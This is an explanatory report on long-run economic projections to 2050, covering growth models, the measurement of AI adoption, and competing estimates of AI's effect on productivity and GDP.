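Economists disagree about whether poor countries are converging on the leader. A review cited by Liu and McKibbin finds a broad consensus against unconditional convergence in income per head across the world. The Australian Treasury therefore gave many countries their own ceilings, set by an index of competitiveness. An earlier OECD method, set out in *A revised approach to productivity convergence in long-term scenarios*, did something similar using schooling, regulation and the quality of institutions. That method explained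 differences in growth poorly, and the data it needed do not exist for most poorer countries. In the OECD's current model, all countries eventually move towards the US level, though mostly after 2100.

### Where the studies agree

Liu and McKibbin express the projections as growth in GDP per head from 2025 to 2050 so that they can be compared. They add studies of single countries to the global ones.

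| | Lowest, per year | Average | Highest | 2000–2019 | GDP per head in 2050 (2024 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1.04% | 1.87% | 2.88% | 2.24% | 131 to 210 |
| Advanced economies | 0.90% | 1.40% | 1.70% | 1.50% | 126 to 155 |
| United States | 0.89% | 1.46% | 2.10% | 1.24% | 126 to 172 |
| China | 1.41% | 3.40% | 6.08% | 8.40% | 144 to 464 |
| India | 1.42% | 4.29% | 7.04% | 5.07% | 144 to 586 |
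| Africa | 0.68% | 1.94% | 5.20% | 1.71% (sub-Saharan) | 119 to 374 |

The assumed speed of convergence has little effect on projections for advanced economies as a group, so the studies' results cluster near the growth of the past two decades. For India, which has much more catching up to do, the highest projection is four times the lowest. South Korea is the exception among rich countries, with projections from 0.70% to 3.06% a year.

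The studies' agreement about rich countries is weak evidence that they are right, because most of them assume that the next 25 years will resemble the last 20 or 30, and nearly all leave out AI. The 22 studies are also not all independent. The US Energy Information Administration and the US Department of Agriculture both rely on the consultancy Oxford Economics, and a model at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology takes its baseline from an earlier OECD model. A purely statistical model by Müller, Stock and Watson, which has no production function, projects world growth of 2.05% a year, close to the average.

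Some of the disagreement about poorer countries may come from the unit of measurement. CEPII and Goldman Sachs project the two highest growth rates for India, and both convert GDP into dollars at market exchange rates that rise as a country gets richer. A stronger rupee raises India's GDP in dollars even if output stays the same. Among projections that use purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, the highest rate is Lee and Song's 5.59%. In their model, investment and technology respond to the size of the workforce, so a shortage of workers can push firms to buy more machines.

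### General equilibrium and the G-Cubed model

A production function treats a country as a single firm whose only link with other countries is catching up with more productive ones. General equilibrium models divide each economy into industries that buy from one another, and connect countries through trade and capital flows. Prices, wages and interest rates adjust until supply matches demand. Most such models solve one year at a time. Liu and McKibbin's model, G-Cubed, solves all years together, so that some households and firms can act on what they expect to happen later. It covers 18 countries and regions, each with six industries.

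This detail helps where industries differ. In 2017 Chinese output per worker was about 60% of the US level in services but 13% in manufacturing, so a single national gap would not show where China could catch up.

The catch-up rates are still set by hand. Other advanced economies don't catch up with the United States. China closes its gap at 2% a year, India, Indonesia and Vietnam start at 1% and rise to 2%, and the rate for Latin America and Africa is zero. The two economists chose these rates so that the model roughly reproduces growth from 2018 to 2024, a period that includes the pandemic. As a result, G-Cubed projects world growth of only 1.26% a year, near the bottom of the projections surveyed.

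They then ran the model with the population frozen at its 2024 size and age structure, and again with faster productivity growth from AI. In the AI run, labour efficiency growth in every region rises to 0.6 percentage points above the baseline by 2030 and stays there until 2050.

| Total growth in GDP per head, 2025–2050 | Population frozen | Baseline | Baseline plus AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 49% | 43% | 59% |
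| Western Europe | 52% | 34% | 58% |
| Japan | 72% | 31% | 66% |
| South Korea | 53% | 36% | 52% |
| China | 121% | 99% | 121% |
| India | 109% | 98% | 108% |

Ageing cuts Japan's growth by more than half and US growth by about an eighth. The assumed gain from AI offsets most or all of the loss everywhere in the table. That result depends on the size of the gain, which the economists chose for illustration, and they describe an equal gain in every region as an upper bound for the countries behind the leader. Climate change has a smaller effect by 2050, lowering world GDP by 2.1% if emissions follow a middle path.

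The AI run also shows how hard it is to check a large model. The boost averages about 0.54 points a year over the period, and a simple production function would add roughly that much to every country's growth. In G-Cubed, the United States gains 0.42 points and Japan 0.92. Liu and McKibbin attribute such differences to links between industries and regions but don't break them down, so a reader can't tell whether Japan's large gain is a real effect or an artifact of the model.

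### What "economic conditions" can mean

Scenario grids often have one axis for the state of the economy, from weak to strong, and others for births or AI. "Weak" and "strong" can refer to several things, which enter the production function in different places.

Underlying productivity is A, and a change in its trend is a growth effect. The European Commission's *2024 Ageing Report* (2023) projects long-term EU growth of almost 1.5% a year and warns that TFP growth could be lower than projected. If the scenarios vary AI separately, the strong-economy case must not already include AI's effect.

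Investment adds to the capital stock, K, and mostly changes the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate. Trade fragmentation, the splitting of the world economy into rival blocs, reduces growth mainly by slowing catch-up, because countries learn from the firms they trade with. In the OECD's equation, a lower openness score would slow catch-up, which would hurt poor countries far more than rich ones. But the OECD holds all such scores constant, and some of its data end in 2022 or 2023, so its baseline doesn't fully reflect recent tariffs.

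Public debt can reduce growth if government borrowing takes savings that firms would have invested, and the CBO gives this as one reason for its lower projection of US productivity. But slow growth also raises debt as a share of GDP, so a scenario that treats low productivity and high debt as independent may count one of them twice.

Baselines differ greatly on debt. The CBO projects that US debt will reach 175% of GDP in 2056. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* puts it at 211% if Congress extends temporary tax cuts and maintains government services. The OECD assumes that from 2027 every country gradually adjusts its budget until debt settles at its 2026 share of GDP. A scenario that takes GDP from the OECD and debt from the CBO therefore combines incompatible assumptions about government budgets.

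The frequency of crises is the hardest condition to fit into these projections. Most of the models project potential output, which is what an economy could produce at normal levels of employment, so they include no recessions.

### Recessions and trend growth

Suppose a recession in 2030 cuts the invented country's GDP by 4%. The table compares the recession's effects in 2050 with those of slower productivity growth.

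| | GDP in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $970 billion |
| Recession, with full recovery by 2035 | $970 billion |
| Recession, with the 4% never recovered | $931 billion |
| Three such recessions, none recovered | $858 billion |
| Output per hour grows by 1.0% a year, not 1.5% | $861 billion |

Even the recession with a full recovery costs the country about 12% of one year's GDP in total if the gap closes evenly over five years. GDP in 2050 is the same as it would have been without the recession, because growth during the recovery is faster than the trend. Slower productivity growth has no such rebound, and the GDP lost to it grows a little every year.

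Recessions can also lower GDP permanently. Firms may cancel investment and never return to it, and people who spend years out of work may lose skills, which lowers H. One recession that leaves GDP permanently 4% lower has the same effect on GDP in 2050 as growth that is 0.17 percentage points lower every year. Three such recessions have about the same effect as losing half a percentage point of trend growth.

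The lasting effects of crises are hard to distinguish from slower trend growth. UK productivity has grown much more slowly since the financial crisis, and productivity growth has also slowed in other advanced economies. Economists have proposed many explanations, including weaker investment, fewer new firms, slower technical progress and errors in measurement. Someone who attributes the whole slowdown to the crisis will project that every future crisis greatly reduces output by 2050, while someone who attributes it to technology will project small effects from crises and a large effect from low trend growth.

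## How the spread of AI is measured and projected

AI can raise output per hour only if people use it, so a scenario that includes AI has to project its spread up to 2050. The projection has to start from the current level of adoption, and published figures for 2026 range from 16% to almost 90%.

### Firms, workers and hours

The US Census Bureau has the most representative figure for AI use among firms. Every two weeks it sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that in the latest results 25.0% of businesses had used AI and 28.2% expected to be using it in six months.

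That figure counts a bank and a corner shop as one business each. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) charted the same survey by firm size up to early October 2026. About 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21% to 23% of firms with fewer than ten. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), weights each firm by its number of employees. Around the start of 2026, the 18% of firms that used AI employed 32% of workers.

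Surveys of workers give higher figures. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. Newsroom America reported the same month that the Census Bureau's household survey put the share of workers using AI at 55%. The bureau's figures of 25% and 55% for the same country are both correct.

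Part of the gap comes from the time window, since someone who used AI twice last spring counts as a user in Gallup's survey but not in one that covers only the past two weeks. Another part comes from use that firms don't report. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, estimates that about 41% of workers used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for their jobs in November 2025. If all of these workers were at firms that reported using AI, the share could not exceed 32%, even if every employee there used it. Government staff, whom the business survey leaves out, may explain some of the difference. The remaining users probably work for firms where the person answering the survey doesn't know about their use or doesn't count it.

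Measuring AI use by hours gives the lowest figure. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms use AI and that more than two thirds of executives use it regularly, but for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is under 4% of a 40-hour week.

Some of the highest figures come from unrepresentative samples. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data cover customers of Ramp, a payment card and expense software company, and these customers may well be keener on new software than the average firm. *AI adoption in 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich (2026), gives the exact figure as 55.9%. It also cites a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey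 in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly use AI, but more than a third of those respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

South Korea has the widest contrast between the measured shares of firms and workers using AI. In *Transforming the Future*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), economists at the Bank of Korea and the International Monetary Fund, cite an official business survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 1.4% in 2017 to 4.3% in 2022. In *Rapid Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Its Productivity Effects*, the Bank of Korea economists Kim, Oh and Suh (2025) found that 63.5% of workers use generative AI.

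Much of that contrast comes from when the surveys were taken and what they counted. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, between the two surveys. The 63.5% also includes private use. HRM Asia's *Over half of South Korea’s workforce now uses GenAI* gives 51.8% for use at work, from a sample of 5,512 employees in May and June 2025. It compares this with 26.5% in the United States, but the American figure dates from 2024. Allen's 41% for late 2025 suggests a much smaller gap between the countries.

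The most useful measure for projecting output would be the share of working time or tasks in which people use AI, because a firm counts as an adopter whether one employee uses it or all of them do. But data on this measure cover the shortest period and are the poorest in quality. Most projections therefore rely on the share of firms or the share of workers using AI, and comparing two projections requires knowing which measure each one uses.

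### The S-shaped curve and its ceiling

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as only the reluctant remain. The standard formula for this is the logistic curve:

**A(t) = C / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))**

A(t) is the share of firms, workers or tasks using the technology in year t. C is the ceiling that the share eventually approaches, and r is how fast it does so. The midpoint, m, is the year when adoption reaches half its ceiling and grows fastest.

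The formula fits the past spread of many technologies well, but it is harder to fit to one that has only begun to spread. Long before the midpoint m, the curve is almost the same as exponential growth, C × e^(−rm) × e^(rt). Early data can therefore determine r and the product C × e^(−rm), but not the ceiling C by itself. Doubling the ceiling and setting the midpoint 0.69/r years later gives almost the same early numbers.

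Suppose the share of firms using AI in the invented country has followed one of these two curves, and nobody knows which:

| Share of firms using AI | Ceiling 45% (r = 0.75, m = 2025.7) | Ceiling 90% (r = 0.65, m = 2027.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 2023 | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| 2024 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| 2025 | 16.7% | 15.6% |
| 2026 | 25.0% | 25.8% |
| 2027 | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| 2030 | 43.3% | 76.0% |
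| 2050 | 45.0% | 90.0% |

Up to 2026 the curves are never more than 1.1 percentage points apart, a gap that a survey could easily miss, yet one ends up twice as high as the other. In this example the forecaster would need only about another year to tell them apart, because the lower curve has already passed its midpoint and is starting to flatten. With later midpoints the wait would be longer. Forecasters can determine the ceiling from the data only once growth has begun to slow.

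The real American data are worse than those in the example. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in "any of its business functions". On Willison's chart, about 12% of the largest firms answered yes in September 2025 and about 30% by February 2026. Most of that jump must come from the new wording. Joining the two series therefore greatly exaggerates the growth in AI use, but keeping them separate leaves only one year of data from which to estimate three unknowns.

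The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in government documents. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that, after the change, 13.9% of businesses did not know whether they used AI. Nobody has established that the new name caused the confusion, but the wording change falls in the middle of the only comparable series.

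Firms' plans are a better guide, though only for the next six months. According to TechInformed, researchers at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that in 2023 businesses expected AI use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that plans for the first half of 2025 were in line with what followed. Lichtenberg reports that actual use is now 2.3 points above what firms predicted six months earlier. In three years, firms have gone from expecting too much growth to expecting too little, and their plans don't indicate the level at which adoption will stop rising.

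### How long earlier technologies took

Because there is so little data on AI, forecasters often base its speed of adoption on that of earlier technologies. The usual example is the electric motor, from the economic historian Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Owners had laid out their factories around one steam engine that turned long overhead shafts. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor changed little. The main advantage came from giving each machine its own motor, but that required a new kind of factory, and few owners would pay for one before the old one wore out.

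Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used much broader data in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that the lag was shorter for newer technologies. The lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, not when most people there use it, so it can't simply replace the midpoint in the formula above.

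The speeds at which home computers and AI spread can be compared by solving the logistic formula for the growth rate r, using adoption shares at two dates and a ceiling of 100%. Going from 10% to 90% adoption then takes 4.4/r years. The home computer figures come from the US Census Bureau. The AI figures come from Gallup, and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports those for 2025.

| | Earlier share | Later share | Speed (r) | Years from 10% to 90% |
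|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of US factory power | 5% (1899) | 50% (1919) | 0.15 | 30 |
| Computers, share of US homes | 8% (1984) | 51% (2000) | 0.16 | 28 |
| AI at work, a few times a year or more | 45% (2025) | 53% (2026) | 0.32 | 14 |
| AI at work, a few times a week or more | 23% (2025) | 32% (2026) | 0.45 | 10 |
| AI at work, every day | 10% (2025) | 16% (2026) | 0.54 | 8 |

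AI is spreading two to four times as fast as the personal computer and the internet did. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) cites a consistent finding from Stanford University that generative AI reached a majority of people within three years, sooner than either of the older technologies. One reason is that AI runs on phones and computers people already own, over an internet connection they already pay for.

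The AI rows are calculated from a single year's change, so an error of one point in either survey would shift r noticeably. The calculation also sets the ceiling for daily use at 100%, meaning that everyone eventually uses AI every day. If the ceiling is 40% instead, the same two figures give an r of 0.69, and daily use would level off within about a decade.

The choice of starting year also affects how fast AI seems to have spread compared with electricity. Counted from ChatGPT's release, AI took three years to reach majority use, but Korean firms were using AI in 2017, and machine learning had been in commercial use for many years before that. David measured electrification from the first power stations, when electric motors were expensive and rare. Comparing that with AI's spread since its first popular product makes AI look faster than it is.

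In David's account, rebuilding the factories was the slow part, and there are only faint signs so far of an equivalent for AI. Gallup found in August 2026 that 49% of employees worked for an organisation that had brought in AI tools, but only 26% said that it had communicated a clear plan for using them. In May, 14% of employees at organisations with AI strongly agreed that AI had transformed how work gets done there. The 30 years that electric motors took may therefore be a reasonable guide to how long reorganising work around AI will take, though it is a poor guide to how quickly people start using AI.

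### The technology changes while it spreads

AI is gaining new uses as it spreads, whereas electric motors improved between 1899 and 1919 but kept doing the same job. Yango cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year. Most of the growth in output therefore came from better and cheaper AI rather than higher spending. Gallup nevertheless counts a clerk who had a chatbot reword emails in 2023 the same way as a programmer who has an AI agent write and test code in 2026.

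This undermines the ceiling. A ceiling fitted to data up to 2026 can at best describe how widely people will use AI of about the present kind. It contains no information about AI in 2040. A scenario therefore needs two assumptions, one for capability, meaning the share of tasks AI can do, and one for adoption, the share of those tasks in which people actually use it. Multiplying them gives the share of all work done with AI. With invented figures for 2050:

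| | People use AI in 45% of the tasks it can do | People use AI in 90% of the tasks it can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 30% of tasks | 13.5% of all work | 27% of all work |
| AI can do 70% of tasks | 31.5% of all work | 63% of all work |

If a scenario varies only adoption and fixes capability at 30%, AI would do no more than 30% of all work even with complete adoption.

The two assumptions also interact over time. By 2050, the AI of 2026 will have had 24 years to spread. If people start by using it for 25% of the tasks it can do, that share would reach about 92% even at the speed of electric motors, so the choice of speed hardly matters. But if AI gains an ability only in 2040, and people first use it in 5% of suitable tasks, the share in 2050 would be about 19% at the speed of electric motors and about 92% at the speed of daily AI use. Historical lags therefore matter most for abilities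 that AI does not have yet, for which there are no adoption data.

Published scenarios make very different assumptions about AI capability. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), holds it fixed. He starts from a 2023 assessment that language models could speed up about 20% of tasks in the US economy. He multiplies this by 23%, the estimated share of those tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years, and gets 4.6% of all tasks. The method is defensible over ten years, though the 2023 assessment has become outdated quickly. Extending it to 2050 would require assuming that AI gains no new capabilities for a quarter of a century.

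In 2023, McKinsey researchers estimated when machines would match people at each of 18 abilities, such as understanding language, and then added time for firms to develop products and adopt them. They concluded that half of today's work activities could be automated between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. That was about a decade earlier than their previous estimate, mainly because of generative AI. Since one technical advance can move the midpoint that far, it is a weak basis for a single central projection to 2050.

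In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh present three scenarios without a central projection. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can handle steadily more complex ones over time. In one scenario, some tasks always remain out of reach. In the other two, machines can do everything people can do after 20 years and after five years, both well before 2050. The ranking is a simplification, since AI already does some very hard things while failing at some easy ones. But readers can see which assumption separates the scenarios and judge how plausible each one is.

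Liu and McKibbin's AI run assumes a boost of 0.6 percentage points but gives no figure for the AI capability or adoption behind it. The boost could come from modest AI in every office or from much stronger AI in a few industries. The same results from adoption surveys over the next few years could support the projection in one case and count against it in the other, so readers can't use them to check it.

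## How AI adoption is turned into an estimate of output

A projection in which people use AI for 13.5% of all work still needs a figure for how much cheaper that work becomes. Since 2023, most economists who estimate AI's effect on output have used a short multiplication:

**gain in TFP = share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth automating × saving in labour cost per task × labour's share of all costs**

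Suppose AI can do a fifth of the work in an office, and using it is profitable for half of that work. Where the office uses AI, the labour cost of the task falls by 30%, and labour makes up 60% of total costs. Total costs fall by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.8%. The office produces as much as before with 1.8% fewer inputs, which is a gain in total factor productivity of about 1.8%.

Hulten's theorem extends this arithmetic to a whole economy by adding up the savings in every task, weighting each by its share of GDP. The theorem is reliable only when the savings are small. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), the journal version of the paper discussed earlier, adds that the theorem applies as long as AI works by making individual tasks cheaper. The formula does not cover new products or faster science.

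### How two estimates came out seventeen times apart

Acemoglu's first two inputs give 4.6% of all tasks. He multiplied this share by a 27% saving in labour cost and by labour's share of costs (about 53%, inferred from his result) to get a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years. He then lowered the gain to 0.53% because he expects AI to save less on tasks where the right decision depends heavily on context. GDP would rise by more, about 0.9%, because firms would also invest in the equipment that automation requires.

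Goldman Sachs economists had published a much larger figure in 2023. They assumed that AI would eventually automate 25% of all work tasks and raise output per worker by 15%. Multiplying by a labour share of 62% turns this into a TFP gain of 9.2%, about 17 times Acemoglu's. In Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI* (2024), the bank's economist Joseph Briggs traced the gap to its sources:

| | TFP gain, percentage points |
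|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.5 |
| AI can do more tasks | +0.3 |
| Firms automate all of them, including those where it doesn't pay today | +4.3 |
| Larger cost savings per task | +0.9 |
| More output from workers who keep their jobs | +0.8 |
| Displaced workers find new jobs, and new tasks appear | +2.4 |
| **Goldman Sachs' estimate** | **9.2** |

Half of the gap comes from Acemoglu's assumption that only 23% of suitable tasks will be worth automating within ten years. Because the inputs multiply, each one's contribution depends on the order in which they are changed. Removing the 23% assumption alone raises Acemoglu's estimate from 0.66% to 2.9%. Briggs gets a larger effect because he averages over two orders, and in one of them he raises the savings per task before removing the 23%.

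The two estimates also cover different periods. Acemoglu estimated the effect within ten years, while the 9.2% describes an economy at some unspecified date when AI has already spread widely. Goldman's forecast for 2034 implied that AI would make US GDP 6.1% larger, against Acemoglu's 0.9%, which narrows the gap from seventeenfold to sevenfold. Acemoglu said in the same publication that the disagreement was more about timing than about what the technology could eventually do.

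The disagreement over new jobs is harder to settle. Briggs relies on research showing that 60% of today's workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu answers that such job creation is "not a law of nature" and depends on which technologies people choose to build. The historical record supports Briggs's view that displaced workers eventually produce something else, but it is a weak guide to how much of this happens within a decade. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out its most important channels.

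### Which of these inputs are out of date

The share of tasks AI can do is the most outdated input. Acemoglu's figure of 20% dates from 2023. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) reports that Goldman's economists assumed AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. In 2026 AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so both assumptions are too low, at least for that kind of work. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) also objects to low estimates in general, because they count only what models such as GPT-4 could do. It cites a test of ten cognitive abilities on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%.

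The 27% saving in labour cost is also out of date. Acemoglu averaged two experiments and left out a third, in which programmers saved 56%, because its coding task was unusually simple. That was reasonable in 2024, but programmers now give AI much harder work. Briggs calculated that including all the available studies would have raised the figure to 36%.

The 23% was doubtful from the start because it comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, and Acemoglu applied it to language models only because he had nothing better. Prices have also fallen sharply since then. The estimates by Korinek and McKelvey mentioned earlier imply that the price of a given amount of AI work fell by nearly 90% in a year.

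Some newer estimates still use these numbers. Cunningham notes that IMF economists reused all three for Europe in 2025. The Penn Wharton Budget Model kept the 23% in its September 2025 projection but raised the exposed share to 40% of GDP. A recent publication date therefore doesn't guarantee that an estimate reflects current AI, but readers can check by looking up its inputs.

Some inputs to the estimate do not change when AI improves. One is how much of the saving found in experiments carries over to ordinary offices, which depends on how firms organise work. So far, the evidence on this is less encouraging than the experiments.

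### Estimates published in 2026

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published *AI and the global economy* in July 2026. In it, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) put the median estimate of AI's contribution to TFP growth at about 0.5 percentage points a year and call the payoff "uncertain and uneven". Their *Online annex* shows that the median rests on six studies, ranging from Acemoglu to Goldman Sachs, one of them from 2023. Several of the six apply the same task formula with different inputs, so the median is better read as the middle of a set of related calculations than of six independent estimates.

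Once firms have added capital to match, 0.5 points of TFP growth become about 0.75 points of growth in output per worker.

The Congressional Budget Office expects much less. Its February 2026 outlook names generative AI as one source of faster productivity growth, and the American Enterprise Institute's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* gives the amount as 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036. Fortune (2026) reported the same estimate as a level, saying US output will be 1% higher in 2036 than it would have been without AI. That 1% is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the estimate sounds much larger as a level than as a yearly rate.

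*Miracle or Myth*, an OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. It extends the basic formula by letting industries affect one another. When AI makes legal or financial services cheaper, the firms that buy them save money too, which adds to the gain. But the industries whose productivity AI raises most then tend to shrink as a share of GDP because their prices fall, while the share of slow-improving ones such as personal care grows. This shift reduces the overall gain, an effect economists call Baumol's disease.

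The newer OECD work, *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), includes trade and projects that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per head, depending on the country. It measures income because a country that uses little AI can still gain from cheaper imports made with it. It warns that such a country can't rely on these gains to stay competitive, particularly in the industries most exposed to AI.

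The IMF's range for the world is similar. Its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said in January 2026 that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth in the medium term, according to a Reuters report carried by AL24 News.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because some measure TFP, some GDP and some income. Cunningham's table of forecasts, which runs from 0.07 to 30 points of extra growth a year, mixes the measures in a single column. But most of the spread comes from a few studies in which AI eventually does nearly everything.

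### Ten years of gains and the other fourteen

Most of these estimates cover about ten years, but a projection to 2050 covers 24. Extending the yearly figure to 2050 assumes that AI will add as much to growth in the 2040s as it did while firms were first adopting it.

The task formula gives a one-time rise in the level of output. Once AI has cut the cost of the tasks it can do, output stays higher than it would have been, but growth returns to its old rate. Dividing the gain by ten produces a yearly figure that looks like a lasting rise in growth. The table shows the difference for the invented country, where output per hour would grow by 1.5% a year without AI.

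| AI's boost to yearly growth in output per hour | GDP in 2050 if the boost lasts 10 years | GDP in 2050 if it lasts 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $970 billion | $970 billion |
| 0.1 points | $979 billion | $993 billion |
| 0.5 points | $1,018 billion | $1,091 billion |
| 1.5 points | $1,123 billion | $1,379 billion |

Mistakenly applying the boost to annual growth for 24 years instead of ten inflates GDP in 2050 by 7% if the boost is 0.5 points, and by 23% if it is 1.5 points. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* gives the 1.5-point figure for a ten-year period of widespread adoption, so the 24-year column goes beyond its estimate.

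The Penn Wharton projection illustrates a level effect. In it, AI makes the US economy 1.5% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be, and the gain grows to almost 3% in 2055 and 3.7% in 2075. AI's contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades. If the first decade's average contribution continued to 2055, the GDP gain would be about 4.6%, roughly 50% more than projected.

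However, stopping the gain after ten years is at least as strong an assumption, because it implies that AI acquires no important new abilities after the mid-2030s. Each new ability would bring another round of cost savings, and a long enough series of one-time increases in output is hard to tell from a permanently higher growth rate.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, identify two kinds of technology that raise growth for a long time. A general purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps prompting new inventions in the industries that use it. An invention in the method of invention, such as the microscope, makes research itself more productive. If AI belongs to either kind, a projection to 2050 based on the ten-year figure would be too low.

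A 2023 calculation by Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek shows how much depends on whether AI raises only the level of output or also its growth rate. They assumed that AI would make people who do cognitive work 30% more productive and that such work makes up 60% of the economy, so output would be 18% higher after ten years than without AI. That gain alone would leave output after 20 years about 59% above its starting point, compared with roughly 35% without AI. If yearly growth also rose by one percentage point, on the assumption that better-equipped researchers would invent faster, output would nearly double over the same 20 years.

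### The case for much faster growth

Some economists and many AI researchers think even these figures are far too low. They start from the production function, in which growth from investment alone slows for lack of workers. If machines could do everything workers do, this shortage would no longer matter, and doubling the machines would double output.

Full automation alone would not be enough for rapid growth. Growth in a fully automated economy equals the share of output invested, times the output each dollar of capital produces in a year, minus the share of capital that wears out. With 20% of output invested, capital worth 3.4 years of output and 4% wearing out, growth would be 20% ÷ 3.4 − 4%, or about 1.9% a year, which is an ordinary rate. But machines also get better and cheaper, which raises the output from each dollar of capital. If that output reached a dollar a year, growth would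 be 20% − 4% = 16%.

AI that does research strengthens the argument. Better ideas make machines more productive, which raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research. A human research workforce can grow only as fast as people are born and trained, whereas a firm can run more copies of an AI researcher by buying more chips.

In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, from the previous section, growth reaches about 18% a year. If the invented country grew normally until 2040 and then by 18% a year, its GDP in 2050 would be about $4.6 trillion, nearly five times the baseline. In their model, wages would also fall by about 85% because labour would no longer be scarce.

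GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI, projects world growth of 30% a year by 2035 under its default settings. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect that in the United States within ten years, and the group built the model for qualitative insight rather than precise figures. GATE also assumes that a planner chooses how much to invest for everyone's long-run benefit. This planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, whereas Aldasoro and colleagues put actual AI-related investment at $500 billion. Investors are not behaving as if GATE's returns were available, though they may be too timid or held back by shortages and borrowing limits.

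### The weak-link reply

The main reply is that an economy can be held back by whatever it does worst. Charles Jones, the economist who pointed to the long record of 2% growth, notes that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). He illustrates why with the space shuttle Challenger, which one failed part destroyed in 1986, however good the others were.

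Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The key number in their model is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value.

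Suppose that cognitive work earns a third of GDP, as they assume, and that AI multiplies the output of that work while everything else stays the same. The model gives:

| Output of cognitive work | GDP if σ = 0.5 | GDP if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | +20% | +14% |
| 10 times as large | +43% | +19% |
| 100 times as large | +49% | +19% |
| Unlimited | +50% | +19% |

At σ = 0.5 going from ten times to infinity adds just seven points, and at 0.3 it adds almost nothing. The last row follows from a formula, in which *s* is the share of GDP earned by the automated work:

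**GDP after ÷ GDP before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))**

Jones and Tonetti report 18% for σ = 0.3, though the formula gives 19%. Unlimited automation of software, which is about 2% of US GDP, adds only 2% to GDP even at σ = 0.5.

This calculation is deliberately simple and leaves the freed workers idle. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and half of that is for cognitive work. If everyone whose job AI took over moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, those jobs would have twice as many workers. At σ = 0.3, GDP would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Spread over 24 years, that is about 1.7% of extra growth a year, more than Goldman's 1.5 points and lasting more than twice as long. The assumption is generous, since an accountant would need time to become a good electrician. But the gap between the two figures shows that the answer depends on what displaced workers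 do next, which Briggs and Acemoglu also disagreed about.

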